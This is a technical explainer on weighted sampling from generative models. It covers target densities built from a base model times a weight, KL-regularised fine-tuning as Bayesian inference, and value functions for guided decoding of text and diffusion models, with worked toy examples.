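# Sampling from generative models weighted by a target density

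## What it means to weight a generative model by a target density

A generative model produces new text, images or other data resembling its training data. Some outputs are more likely than others, so the model defines a probability distribution over everything it could produce. Users often want a somewhat different distribution, such as one that gives equally fluent text but favours correct answers, or one that gives similar photographs but mostly of dogs. One way to get it is to multiply the model's probability for each output by a number that expresses how desirable the output is, then sample outputs in proportion to the product. *Efficient Weighted Sampling via Score-based Generative Models* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) defines this weighted sampling as drawing from a density proportional to the product of a base density and a weight function.

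Writing down that product takes one line. Drawing from it is hard, and the reasons lie in how generative models build their outputs.

### Text, one token at a time

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the tokens written so far, the network computes a score for every entry in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The sampler draws one token, appends it and runs the network again. The technical name for such a model is autoregressive. Its probability for a whole text x of n tokens is a product:

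p0(x) = p0(x₁) · p0(x₂ | x₁) · … · p0(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

Drawing each token in turn therefore gives an exact sample from p0. Anyone who can see the token probabilities can also compute the exact probability of a finished text, and the network can process all positions in parallel because the whole text is already known.

The network's probability for a first token has to represent the combined probability of every text that begins with that token, but the network never adds up the probabilities of the possible continuations. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) describes autoregressive training as a way of absorbing that sum into the network's output. Weighting the texts changes these sums, and the base model was not trained on the new ones.

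### Images out of noise

Diffusion models start from a corruption process that their designers fix in advance. It gradually turns data into noise, and the model's job, as Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, put it, is to run in the opposite direction through the same intermediate distributions. In symbols, the noised version of an image x at time t, with t between 0 and 1, is

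xₜ = aₜ·x + bₜ·ε

where ε is Gaussian noise. The factor bₜ starts at zero and grows relative to aₜ until almost nothing of the image remains at t = 1. During training the network receives xₜ and predicts the noise that went into it. The best possible prediction equals the score multiplied by −bₜ. The score is the gradient of the log density of noised images, and it gives the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable.

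Flow-matching models use the same mixture of image and noise, but their networks predict a velocity, the rate at which a point moves along the path between image and noise. Dai and Du show that the velocity, like the noise prediction and the clean-image prediction, can be computed from the score with coefficients that depend only on t.

To generate an image, a sampler starts from pure noise and works back to t = 0 in many small steps. A stochastic sampler follows a stochastic differential equation and adds fresh noise along the way, so the same starting noise can lead to many images. A deterministic sampler follows an ordinary differential equation, so the starting noise determines the image. With an exact score and small enough steps, both samplers produce the same distribution of images.

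Neither makes the probability of the final image readily available. In the stochastic case each step is a Gaussian perturbation, so the density of a complete path from noise to image is a simple product. Many paths end at the same image, though, and its density is an integral over all of them, as Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Amortizing intractable inference in diffusion models for vision, language, and control*, set out. The deterministic case has one path per image, and the log density follows from how much the flow stretches or squeezes space along it:

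log p0(x) = log N(z) + ∫₀¹ div v(xₜ, t) dt

Here z is the noise at the other end of the path, N is the Gaussian density of the noise, v is the velocity and div v, its divergence, measures local stretching. Ai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Distillation for Fast Likelihood Evaluation and Sampling in Flow-based Models*, report that computing this integral for one accurate likelihood usually takes 100 to 1,000 network evaluations. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) notes that the result is typically still approximate, because the learned score and the numerical solution are both approximate. Ai and colleagues cut the number of evaluations by two orders of magnitude with a network that also predicts the accumulated divergence, but they demonstrated this on images no larger than 64 by 64 pixels.

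### The weight, the target and a two-token example

A weight φ takes a finished output and returns a non-negative number. Together with the base model p0 it defines the target density σ:

σ(x) = p0(x)φ(x) / Z, where Z = Σ p0(x)φ(x)

The sum runs over all possible outputs, and for images it becomes an integral. The normalising constant Z makes the target's probabilities sum to one, and it equals the average weight of the base model's outputs. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) note in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* that every prompt has its own Z.

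The weight may be a classifier's probability that an image shows a dog. It may be 1 for answers that pass a checker and 0 for all others, in which case the target is simply the base model conditional on passing. It may even favour bad outputs: in automated red-teaming, testers look for a model's harmful responses, and Zhao and colleagues treat that as sampling from a target too. With a reward r, the usual weight is φ(x) = exp(r(x)/β), which is also where reward maximisation with a penalty for leaving the base model ends up. A small temperature β means a strong effect. (Conventions differ here. *Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference* (2026) multiplies the reward by β, so that a large β is the strong setting.)

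In a toy example, a language model outputs two tokens. The first is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. The second is X or Y, and X has probability 0.9 after A and 0.5 after B. The weight is 4 for the output BY and 1 for every other output.

| Output | Base p0 | Weight φ | p0·φ | Target σ | Last token reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AX | 0.54 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.3375 | 0.54 |
| AY | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.0375 | 0.06 |
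| BX | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| BY | 0.20 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.32 |

The products sum to Z = 1.6, and dividing by 1.6 gives the target. BY rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The other three outputs lose probability but keep their proportions, so AX is 2.7 times as likely as BX both before and after weighting. In general, outputs with equal weights keep the relative odds they had under the base model, and an output that the base model cannot produce stays impossible.

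### Easy to evaluate, hard to sample

For text, evaluating the target up to Z takes little compute. One pass of the network gives p0(x), and one call to the scorer gives φ(x). These values are enough to compare two outputs. In the toy model, BY is 0.80/0.54, or about 1.5 times, as likely as AX. Z is much harder to compute because it is a sum over all possible outputs. The toy model has only four, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of length 100. Even the exact value of Z would not be enough to determine how a sampler should choose the first token.

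The first token is hard to sample correctly. It is B with probability 0.625 under the target, compared with 0.4 under the base model, so B becomes the more likely first token. But the weight applies to complete outputs, and BY receives its weight of 4 only once Y has been generated. Zhao and colleagues call such a target non-causal, because a sampler needs a sum over all possible continuations to draw the early tokens correctly.

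Suppose the sampler ignores this, draws the first token from the base model and applies the weight only at the last token. After A, the probabilities don't change. After B, the products are 0.5 for X and 2 for Y, which normalise to 0.2 and 0.8, the target's probabilities for the second token after B. But the first token still has the wrong distribution, so BY has probability 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 instead of 0.5. AX is now 6.75 times as likely as BX, although the two have the same weight.

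The error comes from normalising each branch separately. The products sum to 1 after A and to 2.5 after B, so dividing each branch by its own total discards the information that B was the better opening. Dai and Du derive the general version of this error for two language models multiplied together token by token. The result is off by a product of per-token totals, which depend on the text so far. An exact sampler has to correct each choice for what may follow, using an average over continuations that is as intractable as Z.

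Diffusion models have the same difficulty, with a half-denoised image in place of the unfinished sentence. Sampling the target requires the score of noised versions of the target's images, but the base model's score describes noised versions of its own images. Weighting the images and then adding noise gives a different distribution from adding noise and then weighting. According to *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026), most partial trajectories also carry little information about whether the final reward will be high.

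For images, even evaluating p0(x) is hard, since it takes hundreds of network evaluations. The same paper defines its target over whole denoising paths, as the base probability of the path times the weight of the image at its end. The weight depends only on the final image, so integrating over the intermediate steps leaves p0(x)φ(x), and a sampler that draws paths from the correct distribution also draws images from the correct distribution. Path densities are products of Gaussians, which are easy to compute.

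### Importance weights and the two KL divergences

In practice a sampler draws from some distribution q that is not quite the target. This distribution is the proposal, and the importance weight of an output is

w(x) = p0(x)φ(x) / q(x)

The importance weight w is large for outputs that q produces too rarely relative to the target and small for those it produces too often. The expected value of w under q is Z. The weight equals φ when q is the base model, and it equals Z for every output when q is the target.

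The last-token shortcut is a convenient proposal q. Its importance weights are 1 for AX and AY and 2.5 for BX and BY, which restore the factors that normalising removed. Their average is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.6. Importance weighting requires q to give some probability to every output the target can produce, because weights can't correct for outputs that are never sampled. For diffusion models, the weight is usually a ratio of path densities, for the reason given earlier.

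To express the gap between two whole distributions as one number, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log( q(x)/p(x) )

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and its value depends on the order of the arguments. Reverse KL, KL(model‖target), averages over samples from the model, while forward KL, KL(target‖model), averages over samples from the target.

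Take a model that always opens with B and then continues exactly as the target would, giving BX 0.2 and BY 0.8. Its reverse KL is log(1/0.625), about 0.47 with natural logarithms. Its forward KL is infinite, because the target produces AX a third of the time and this model never does. (The last-token shortcut, which misses nothing but gets the proportions wrong, scores about 0.10 in both directions.)

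The asymmetry reverses when the weight is zero for some outputs. Reverse KL is then infinite if the model gives any forbidden output positive probability, while forward KL rises only to the extent that this takes probability away from permitted outputs. Dai and Du explain that a model that cannot match the target exactly will, if trained on forward KL, spread over all the successful solutions in its training samples and may also produce some failures. Training on reverse KL makes the model avoid failures, but it may drop some of the solutions. Which mistake is worse depends on the use, since dropped solutions hardly matter when one correct answer is enough but matter a great deal when the goal is a varied set of images.

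### Paying for each sample, or paying once

One strategy is to keep the base model frozen and use extra computation for each output at inference time, such as more draws, more calls to the scorer or more network evaluations per image. The alternative is amortisation, which means training a model whose ordinary samples already follow the target, so that the computation used in training is spread over all later outputs. If training takes C units of computation and the inference-time method adds c units per output, training uses less computation overall after C/c outputs. This assumes that both methods come equally close to the target and that the weight stays the same.

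The weight often changes from task to task. Kim and colleagues call it computationally infeasible in practice to retrain or fine-tune a large model for each new target. They say this to motivate a method for frozen models, but it applies whenever the weight changes. A frozen model needs only a new scorer for each target. Using a frozen model may also be the only option, because training requires access to the model's parameters, and some commercial models return only text. Dai and Du observe that the target requires only samples from the generator and evaluations of the scorer, so some inference-time methods still work on such models.

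Amortisation partly avoids the need to retrain for each new weight. Venkatraman and colleagues give the sampler the condition as an input, such as the desired image class, so that one training run covers a whole family of weights, including some not seen in training. A different kind of weight still requires retraining.

Many methods combine the two. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) keeps its diffusion model frozen but collects trajectories from it and fits auxiliary quantities to them. This is done once or infrequently, and each sample then requires further computation. A trained model that falls short of the target can also serve as a proposal, with importance weights correcting the remaining error. The better the model covers the target, the fewer candidates the correction needs. If training has concentrated the model on a few solutions, the others will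 seldom appear among the candidates to be reweighted.

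## Where the target density comes from

Developers who fine-tune a language model on human feedback usually begin with a reward model, a network that predicts which of two texts a person would prefer. They then train the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty for moving away from the base model. If q is the distribution of the model in training, the quantity to maximise is

J(q) = E_q[r(x)] − β·KL(q‖p0)

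where E_q is the average over outputs drawn from q. No target density appears in this formula, but a few lines of algebra produce one, along with the exponential weight.

### The identity

Let σ(x) = p0(x)·exp(r(x)/β)/Z. Its logarithm is log p0(x) + r(x)/β − log Z, and putting that into the definition of the KL divergence gives

KL(q‖σ) = E_q[log q(x) − log p0(x) − r(x)/β + log Z]

KL(q‖σ) = KL(q‖p0) − E_q[r(x)]/β + log Z

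Multiplying by −β and rearranging yields the identity:

E_q[r(x)] − β·KL(q‖p0) = −β·KL(q‖σ) + β·log Z

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the divergence is zero at q = σ and positive everywhere else. So the target σ is the unique maximiser of J, and the maximum is β·log Z. This requires Z to be finite, which an upper bound on the reward guarantees. If the network cannot represent σ exactly, the best model it can represent is the one with the smallest reverse KL to σ.

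In the two-token example with β = 1 and r = log φ, the output BY has a reward of log 4, about 1.386, and every other output has a reward of zero.

| Model | Expected reward | KL from base | J | Reverse KL to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.277 | 0 | 0.277 | 0.193 |
| Last-token shortcut | 0.444 | 0.077 | 0.367 | 0.103 |
| Target | 0.693 | 0.223 | 0.470 | 0 |
| Always BY | 1.386 | 1.609 | −0.223 | 0.693 |

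The last two columns add up to 0.470 in every row, which is log Z, with Z = 1.6. Always writing BY gives twice the target's expected reward, but it scores lower than even the base model after the penalty.

In *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, Dymetman (2026) traces the exponential form to control theory in the 2000s and remarks that researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it.

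### What β does

Weighting multiplies the odds of x over x′ by exp((r(x) − r(x′))/β). In the two-token example, BY has a weight of 4^(1/β), so its target probability is 1/3 at β = 2, 0.5 at β = 1, 0.8 at β = 0.5 and 0.98 at β = 0.25. The target approaches the base model as β goes to infinity, because all weights approach 1. As β shrinks to zero, all the probability moves to the outputs with the highest reward, and any that tie share it in the proportions they had under the base model.

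The move can be abrupt. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) groups outputs by the strategy they use to solve a problem. If the best strategy has probability s under the base model and beats every other by at least Δ in reward, its probability under the target is at least

s / (s + (1 − s)·exp(−Δ/β))

For s = 0.01 and Δ = 1 the bound is about 0.03 at β = 1 and above 0.99 at β = 0.1.

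Ties are common when an automatic checker gives a reward of 1 to correct answers and 0 to wrong ones. β then affects the total share of correct answers but not their relative probabilities, so a correct solution that the base model produces a thousand times less often than another stays a thousand times rarer in the target. *SAGE* (2026) describes this suppression of improbable solutions as a structural property of the objective. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that with equal rewards and a weak penalty, the target itself tends to be concentrated, so even a perfect optimiser would return little variety.

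### Fine-tuning as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, first consider reward maximisation without the KL penalty (β = 0). A model then maximises expected reward by always returning the single highest-scoring text. They point out that neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent this collapse, because spreading probability over other texts always lowers the average reward. They argue that a full distribution is useful even when a user needs only one translation, because it also measures the model's uncertainty and because the single most probable output is often poor.

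With the penalty, the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) acts as the likelihood, and σ is the posterior. To make the likelihood an actual probability, Korbak and colleagues introduce a yes-or-no variable O that is "yes" for a text x with probability exp(r(x)). This is a valid probability if no reward exceeds zero, and any reward with an upper bound can be shifted down to meet that condition, since a constant added to r cancels in Z. If r(x) is the log probability that x is inoffensive, then σ at β = 1 is the base model's distribution conditional on inoffensiveness. Fine-tuning becomes variational inference, which searches a family of manageable distributions for the one closest to a posterior. J is then the evidence lower bound, so it never exceeds log Z.

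This reading separates choosing a target from training the model to reach it. A fine-tuned model can write bad text because the target fails to capture what people want or because training missed the target, and the remedies differ. Korbak and colleagues also use this reading to argue that the penalised method works because it matches a distribution rather than because it maximises a reward. Reward maximisation alone degenerates, whereas training on the forward KL to a target, which is not reinforcement learning, gives results comparable with those of the penalised method.

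The analogy with Bayes' rule is looser for a preference score than for a classifier. A preference score isn't the probability of any observation, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine β. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) restates the result in more guarded terms, calling exp(r/β) a pseudo-likelihood and σ a Gibbs posterior. Korbak and colleagues concede that their view offers little help in choosing settings such as β. They also don't explain why, in earlier experiments, expected reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the base model.

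The gap between the formula and what training does is larger. Fan notes that the usual algorithms, such as PPO and GRPO, optimise surrogates for J, and claims the equivalence only for the target, not for the trained models. Choosing the surrogate is a research problem too. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how to weight each variant of the KL term so that the surrogate has the same gradient as the intended objective when the training samples come from a model other than the one being trained.

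Even exact optimisation can end far from the posterior. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) computes a small case exactly, with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three and a checker that passes a sequence if its first and last tokens agree. The model in training chose each token from the preceding one alone, so it could not use the first token when choosing the third. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token, whereas the base model conditional on passing gives about 49% to the other six valid sequences. At β = 0.1 the trained model put 97% on a single sequence. The same restricted family contained models much closer to the conditional base model, but they had lower pass rates, and at small β the pass rate dominates J. Dymetman presents the general argument as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

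Some reasoning training omits the KL penalty. Dymetman cites two papers from 2025 that advocate dropping it as needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning. As β shrinks towards zero, the targets converge to the base model conditional on a correct answer. But when β is exactly zero, every distribution over correct answers earns the maximum, whether it repeats one memorised answer or preserves the base model's full variety. The one a training run approaches depends on the starting point and the algorithm, so the objective no longer defines a posterior for the run to approximate. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to the expected reward itself. On that account, a KL penalty only counteracts that pressure, and developers have to tune it carefully.

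### Weights that are already probabilities

Many targets need no reward model or β because the weight is already a probability. In each row of the following table, multiplying the base distribution by the weight and dividing by Z gives a conditional distribution.

| Wanted output | Base distribution | Weight | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image of a given class | Images from the base model | Classifier's probability of the class | Average probability of the class |
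| Output that meets a hard constraint | Outputs from the base model | 1 if it does, 0 if not | Base model's pass rate |
| Missing middle of a text | Continuations of the opening | Probability of the known ending after opening and middle | Probability of the ending after the opening alone |
| Hidden reasoning behind a known answer | Reasoning chains for the question | Probability of the answer after question and chain | Probability of the answer, averaged over chains |

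When the target is a class of images, weighting the base model by a classifier's probability can leave many images outside the class. Suppose 2% of a base model's images show dogs, and a classifier gives each of them 0.95 and every other image 0.01. The weighted totals are 0.019 for dogs and 0.0098 for everything else, so about a third of the target's images show no dog. Squaring the classifier's probability, which corresponds to using its logarithm as the reward with β = 0.5, raises the share of dogs above 99%.

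With a hard constraint, such as a ban on swearing, the target is the base model conditional on meeting the constraint. Among all distributions that always satisfy the constraint, it is the closest to the base model, with a KL divergence of log(1/Z), where Z is the base model's pass rate. For a pass rate of 10%, this is about 2.3. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2025) uses this distribution as the explicit target for training language models to reason. Reverse-KL training cannot use this target, because a language model gives some probability to every sequence, including the forbidden ones, so the divergence is always infinite. The softened weight exp(r/β) avoids this by giving wrong answers a low weight instead of none.

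Infilling and hidden reasoning use the language model both as the base distribution and as the scorer. In "She opened the … and rain blew in", a model that sees only the opening may well propose "book" for the gap, but the ending is far more probable after "window", so "window" gets a larger weight. For reasoning, suppose the model produces careful chains with probability 0.1 and careless ones with probability 0.9, and that careful chains reach the right answer 90% of the time and careless ones 20%. The probability that a chain is careful and reaches the right answer is then 0.09, and the probability that it is careless and reaches the right answer is 0.18. Conditioning on the right answer therefore raises the share of careful chains from a tenth to a third, but careless chains are still the majority because the weight depends only on the answer.

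The base model's own probability can also serve as the weight: φ(x) = p0(x)^(α−1) gives the power distribution.

### Constraints on averages

Some requirements apply to a collection of outputs rather than to each output. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) gives the example of a model whose texts should all be about sports, with half of them mentioning a female character. A single text can fail the first requirement but not the second. The method targets the distribution that meets the requirements with the smallest KL divergence from the base model.

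Consider one requirement, that a feature f(x) should average μ. The identity with r = λf and β = 1 rearranges to

KL(q‖p0) = KL(q‖σ) + λ·E_q[f(x)] − log Z, where σ(x) = p0(x)·exp(λf(x))/Z

We choose λ so that σ meets the requirement. Every other q that meets it has the same average μ, so the last two terms are the same for all of them, and the divergence from the base model is smallest at q = σ. With several requirements, the weight becomes exp(λ₁f₁(x) + λ₂f₂(x) + …). Varying the coefficients gives an exponential family of distributions.

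If f is 1 for outputs with some property and 0 for the rest, the coefficient has a closed formula. With a share s of such outputs under the base model and a desired share μ,

λ = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − s)/s)

Raising the share of outputs with a property from 20% to 50% requires λ = log 4, which gives each output with the property a weight of 4. BY has these numbers in the two-token example, so the target there is the closest distribution to the base model in which half of all outputs are BY.

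When features interact, their coefficients have to be fitted together. If 40% of all texts mention a female character but only 10% of those about sports do, a coefficient computed from the 40% would raise the share among sports texts only to about 14%. Khalifa and colleagues draw one large batch from the base model and give each text the weight exp(λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂) for trial values of the coefficients. They compute the weighted average of each feature and adjust the coefficients by gradient descent until the averages are close to the desired ones. They use the same batch throughout, since only the weights change. If every text must meet a requirement, its coefficient would grow without limit, but a large finite value is a good approximation. The procedure fails for a feature that never occurs in the batch, because no weight can raise its average above zero.

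Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, observes that such requirements are hard to express as a reward, because a reward scores one text at a time. Rewarding every mention of a female character, with no penalty, would push the share towards 100%. Once λ is known, λf(x) can be used as an ordinary reward for single texts, with β = 1, but the reward designer cannot determine λ without using the base model.

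The same formula makes β easier to interpret when the reward is 1 or 0, since λ is then 1/β. For a target in which 90% of answers are correct, Dymetman calculates a β of about 0.23 if the base model is right 10% of the time and about twice that if it is right half the time. A base model that is already right 90% of the time requires an infinite β, which means no reweighting. Pass rates also differ between prompts. The β that raises a prompt's pass rate from 10% to 90% gives each correct answer a weight of 81, which raises a 1% pass rate to only 45% and a 50% pass rate to almost 99%. Dymetman therefore proposes fixing the desired pass rate instead, estimating the base model's rate from a batch of its samples, and computing β from the two.

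## The value function: how a weight on finished outputs becomes a choice at each step

To sample from the target one token at a time, a program has to correct each choice for what may follow. The value function measures what may follow. For an unfinished text u, it is the average weight of the finished outputs that the base model would produce from u:

V(u) = E_p0[φ(x) | x begins with u]

The value of a finished output is its weight, and the value before the first token is Z. In the two-token example, the value is 1 after A and 2.5 after B. These are the branch totals that the last-token shortcut omitted.

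### The exact rule for the next token

The target's probability that an output begins with u is the sum of p0(x)φ(x)/Z over all outputs that begin with u. Every term contains p0(u), the base model's probability of writing u. Taking it out of the sum leaves the average weight of the continuations:

σ(u) = p0(u)·V(u) / Z

Now let uc be the text u followed by a candidate token c. Dividing σ(uc) by σ(u) gives the target's probability for the next token:

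σ(c | u) = p0(c | u) · V(uc) / V(u)

The first token is therefore B with probability 0.4 × 2.5/1.6 = 0.625, and Y follows B with probability 0.5 × 4/2.5 = 0.8. BY then has probability 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, which is its target. In a longer text, every intermediate value appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so these values cancel and the product over all tokens is p0(x)φ(x)/Z.

The next-token probabilities have to sum to one, which gives a recursion between the values at successive steps:

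V(u) = Σ p0(c | u)·V(uc), summed over the vocabulary

The value function equals Z at the start of a text. Working backwards from the finished outputs would give every value exactly, but the number of texts to visit grows exponentially with their length.

Exact values would make sampling much faster. Suppose an output has 100 tokens, each a choice between two equally likely options, and only one complete sequence passes a checker. Drawing whole outputs until one passes would take about 2¹⁰⁰ attempts, whereas a sampler with exact values would choose correctly at all 100 steps of its first attempt. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) proves that the gap can be exponential. Exact values are usually impractical to compute, so the sampling problem becomes one of estimating the values the rule needs.

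### The same rule for diffusion

For a diffusion model, the unfinished output is a noisy image xₜ. Its value V(xₜ, t) is the average weight of the clean images that could have been behind it. By the same algebra as for text, noised images from the target have density pₜ(xₜ)·V(xₜ, t)/Z, where pₜ is the density of noised images from the base model. Taking the gradient of the logarithm removes Z:

∇ log σₜ(xₜ) = ∇ log pₜ(xₜ) + ∇ log V(xₜ, t)

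The first term on the right is the score that the base model has learned, and the second is the correction that steers it to the target. How far the correction moves the image at each step depends on the noise schedule. With xₜ = aₜ·x + bₜ·ε as before, a stochastic sampler that goes from t to t − Δ computes

x_new = xₜ + Δ·[−f·xₜ + g²·∇ log pₜ(xₜ) + g²·∇ log V(xₜ, t)] + g·√Δ·ξ

Here ξ is fresh Gaussian noise, f = aₜ′/aₜ is the rate at which the corruption process rescales the image, and g² = (bₜ²)′ − 2f·bₜ² is the rate at which it adds noise variance. Primes denote derivatives with respect to t. Without the term in V, this is the base model's sampler. A deterministic sampler leaves out the noise and halves both gradient terms.

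The factor g² comes from the rule for text. Each base step draws from a Gaussian with variance g²Δ, and the exact sampler multiplies that Gaussian by the value after the step divided by the value before it. Over a small step log V is approximately linear, so this multiplication shifts the Gaussian's mean by g²Δ times the slope of log V.

A one-dimensional case shows how the correction changes with the noise level. Suppose the base model produces standard Gaussian numbers, the weight is exp(x), and aₜ² + bₜ² = 1. The target is then a Gaussian with mean 1 and variance 1. Given xₜ, the clean number has mean aₜxₜ and variance bₜ², so V = exp(aₜxₜ + bₜ²/2) and the gradient of log V is aₜ. This gradient is close to zero in heavy noise and rises to 1 as the noise disappears. The gradient of the log weight, evaluated at the noisy point, is 1 at every noise level, which is far too large when the noise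 is heavy.

Some papers call this correction Doob's h-transform, after the probabilist Joseph Doob. *Doob's Lagrangian* (2024) describes the older setting, in which a random process is conditioned to end in a chosen set and h is the probability of reaching that set from the current point. *Training-Free Adaptation of Diffusion Models via Doob's h-Transform* (2026) applies the transform to a frozen score network by adding ∇ log h. Models that denoise discrete tokens have no such gradient, so *D-DOIT* (2026) reweights candidate steps by the value ratio. It notes that computing the values exactly would require complete rollouts from every candidate.

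The starting noise may also need correcting. According to *Posterior Inference in Sequential Models with Soft Value Guidance*, a tutorial covering both text and diffusion models, drawing this noise from the base distribution biases the sampler if the noise still carries information about the final image. If the noise schedule erases this information, every starting point has the same value, Z.

### One object under several names

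Several fields arrived at the value function independently, and their names for it differ by at most a logarithm and a constant.

| Name | Where it is used | Relation to V |
|---|---|---|
| Twist | Sequential Monte Carlo | V times a constant shared by all partial outputs at the same step |
| Soft value | Reinforcement learning | β·log V |
| Soft Q-value of a token | Reinforcement learning | β·log V after the token has been added |
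| h-function | Stochastic processes | V |
| Classifier for noisy images | Classifier guidance | V, if φ is the probability of the wanted class |

The constant in a twist is harmless because it cancels when the sampler normalises. Soft values and soft Q-values are almost the same thing for text, since adding a token has only one possible result. *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) accordingly replaces the Q-value of a token by the value of the extended text. In terms of soft values S = β·log V, the recursion becomes

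S(u) = β·log Σ p0(c | u)·exp(S(uc)/β)

which behaves like an average over the next tokens when β is large and like a maximum when β is small. For diffusion, V(xₜ, t) is the average of V(xₛ, s) over the less noisy images xₛ that the base sampler may reach from xₜ. Probabilists call this the martingale property.

Classifier guidance steers a diffusion model with the gradient of a classifier's log probability. The guidance is exact when the classifier outputs the probability of the class given the noisy image, because that probability is V. *DEFT* (2024) derives the same result from Bayes' rule, which splits the score into an unconditional term and a term for the condition. A classifier trained only on clean images computes φ, and its gradient at a noisy image is generally wrong.

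### Learning the value for text

A network V_θ can learn to estimate the value from examples. The main methods differ in the loss they minimise and the source of their training texts.

| Method | Loss for an unfinished text u | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on rollouts | (V_θ(u) − φ(x))² | Completions x of u by the base model, with their weights |
| Classification of prefixes | −φ(x)·log V_θ(u) − (1 − φ(x))·log(1 − V_θ(u)) | The same, with weights between 0 and 1 |
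| Soft Q-learning | (log V_θ(u) − log E_c[V_θ(uc)])², with c drawn from the base model | Any texts, the base model's next-token probabilities and the weights of finished texts |
| Noise-contrastive classification | −log D(u) if u is from the target, −log(1 − D(u)) if from the base model, with D = V_θ/(1 + V_θ) | Beginnings of target outputs and of base outputs |
| Contrastive twist learning | KL(σ‖π_θ) at each length, where π_θ(u) is proportional to p0(u)·V_θ(u) | Beginnings of target outputs and samples from π_θ |

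Regression works because the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average weight of the completions, which is V(u). Every beginning of a finished text can serve as a training example. The beginnings may come from any source, but the base model must write the completions. If a stronger model wrote them, the network would learn the average weight of that model's completions instead.

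Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, instead trained a classifier to predict from the beginning of a text whether the finished text would have the wanted property. They labelled every beginning of each training text with whether the finished text had it. In one test, the second line of a couplet had to have ten syllables and rhyme with "fear". After seven syllables, the guided model wrote "pretty", which set up the ending "clear". Across 154 opening lines from Shakespeare's sonnets, 44% of the guided model's completions met the rules on metre, rhyme and sentence ending, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and none for the frozen base model. The guided model's lines were less fluent than the base model's.

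Yang and Klein used a separate classifier for each of the three rules and multiplied their probabilities. The product is the correct value only if satisfying each rule is independent of satisfying the others, given the text so far, because otherwise the average of a product differs from the product of the averages.

Soft Q-learning penalises violations of the recursion. The network has to match log φ at the last step and its own estimates one token ahead at earlier steps, with training treating those estimates as fixed. The network can therefore learn from an archive of texts that the base model didn't write. But errors near the end distort the training targets for earlier positions. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoid such self-generated targets in *Q♯* for this reason, calling the technique notoriously unstable with deep networks.

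The contrastive methods use the ratio σ(u)/p0(u), which equals V(u)/Z. In the two-token example, B is 0.625/0.4 = 1.5625 times as common under the target as under the base model, which matches V(B)/Z = 2.5/1.6. *SIXO* (2022) estimates the ratio by training a classifier to tell target samples from base samples. Contrastive twist learning, which Zhao and colleagues introduced, raises log V_θ on beginnings of target outputs and lowers it on beginnings that the current V_θ weights heavily. The two effects balance when π_θ matches the target. Zhao and colleagues chose forward KL so that an early mistake would be less likely to rule out beginnings that lead to highly weighted outputs.

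Both contrastive methods need samples from the target distribution, which is hard to sample. Some tasks allow exact samples. For infilling, a program can have the base model write a text and then treat its last sentences as the known ending, which makes the preceding part an exact target sample for that ending. With a pass-or-fail weight, the base outputs that pass are exact target samples. In other cases, Zhao and colleagues approximate target samples with importance weights, so the quality of the training data depends on the current sampler.

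For rewards, Zhou and colleagues found a way to keep the learning problem simple. Their network learns the distribution of the reward that the base model will earn from u. If an answer is either right or wrong, this is just the probability p(u) of a right answer, and the value follows from

V(u) = p(u)·exp(1/β) + 1 − p(u)

The same network therefore works for every β. Regressing on the weights directly would be harder at small β, because at β = 0.1 a right answer weighs about 22,000 times as much as a wrong one. Among versions of the method, classification beat squared error by 0.9 percentage points on validation problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions, and by 2 points on the harder MATH set. Training on all beginnings of a completion instead of one improved accuracy by 1.8 and 2.9 points, respectively.

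### Decoding with a learned value

At each step, a decoder runs the base model on the text so far, estimates the value after each candidate token, multiplies these estimates by the base probabilities, normalises and draws a token. The base model stays frozen, and the value network can be much smaller. Scoring a whole vocabulary takes a lot of computation, so *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) scores only the tokens that the base model ranks highest. Yang and Klein kept the top 200. Every other token then has probability zero, even if its value is high.

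Some decoders multiply each base probability by the exponential of the expected reward. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) does this with a network trained on the reward itself. The target requires the expectation of the exponential, which is larger whenever the reward is uncertain. In the two-token example with β = 1, the expected reward after B is half of log 4, so the multiplier is 2 instead of 2.5 and B gets probability 0.57 instead of 0.625.

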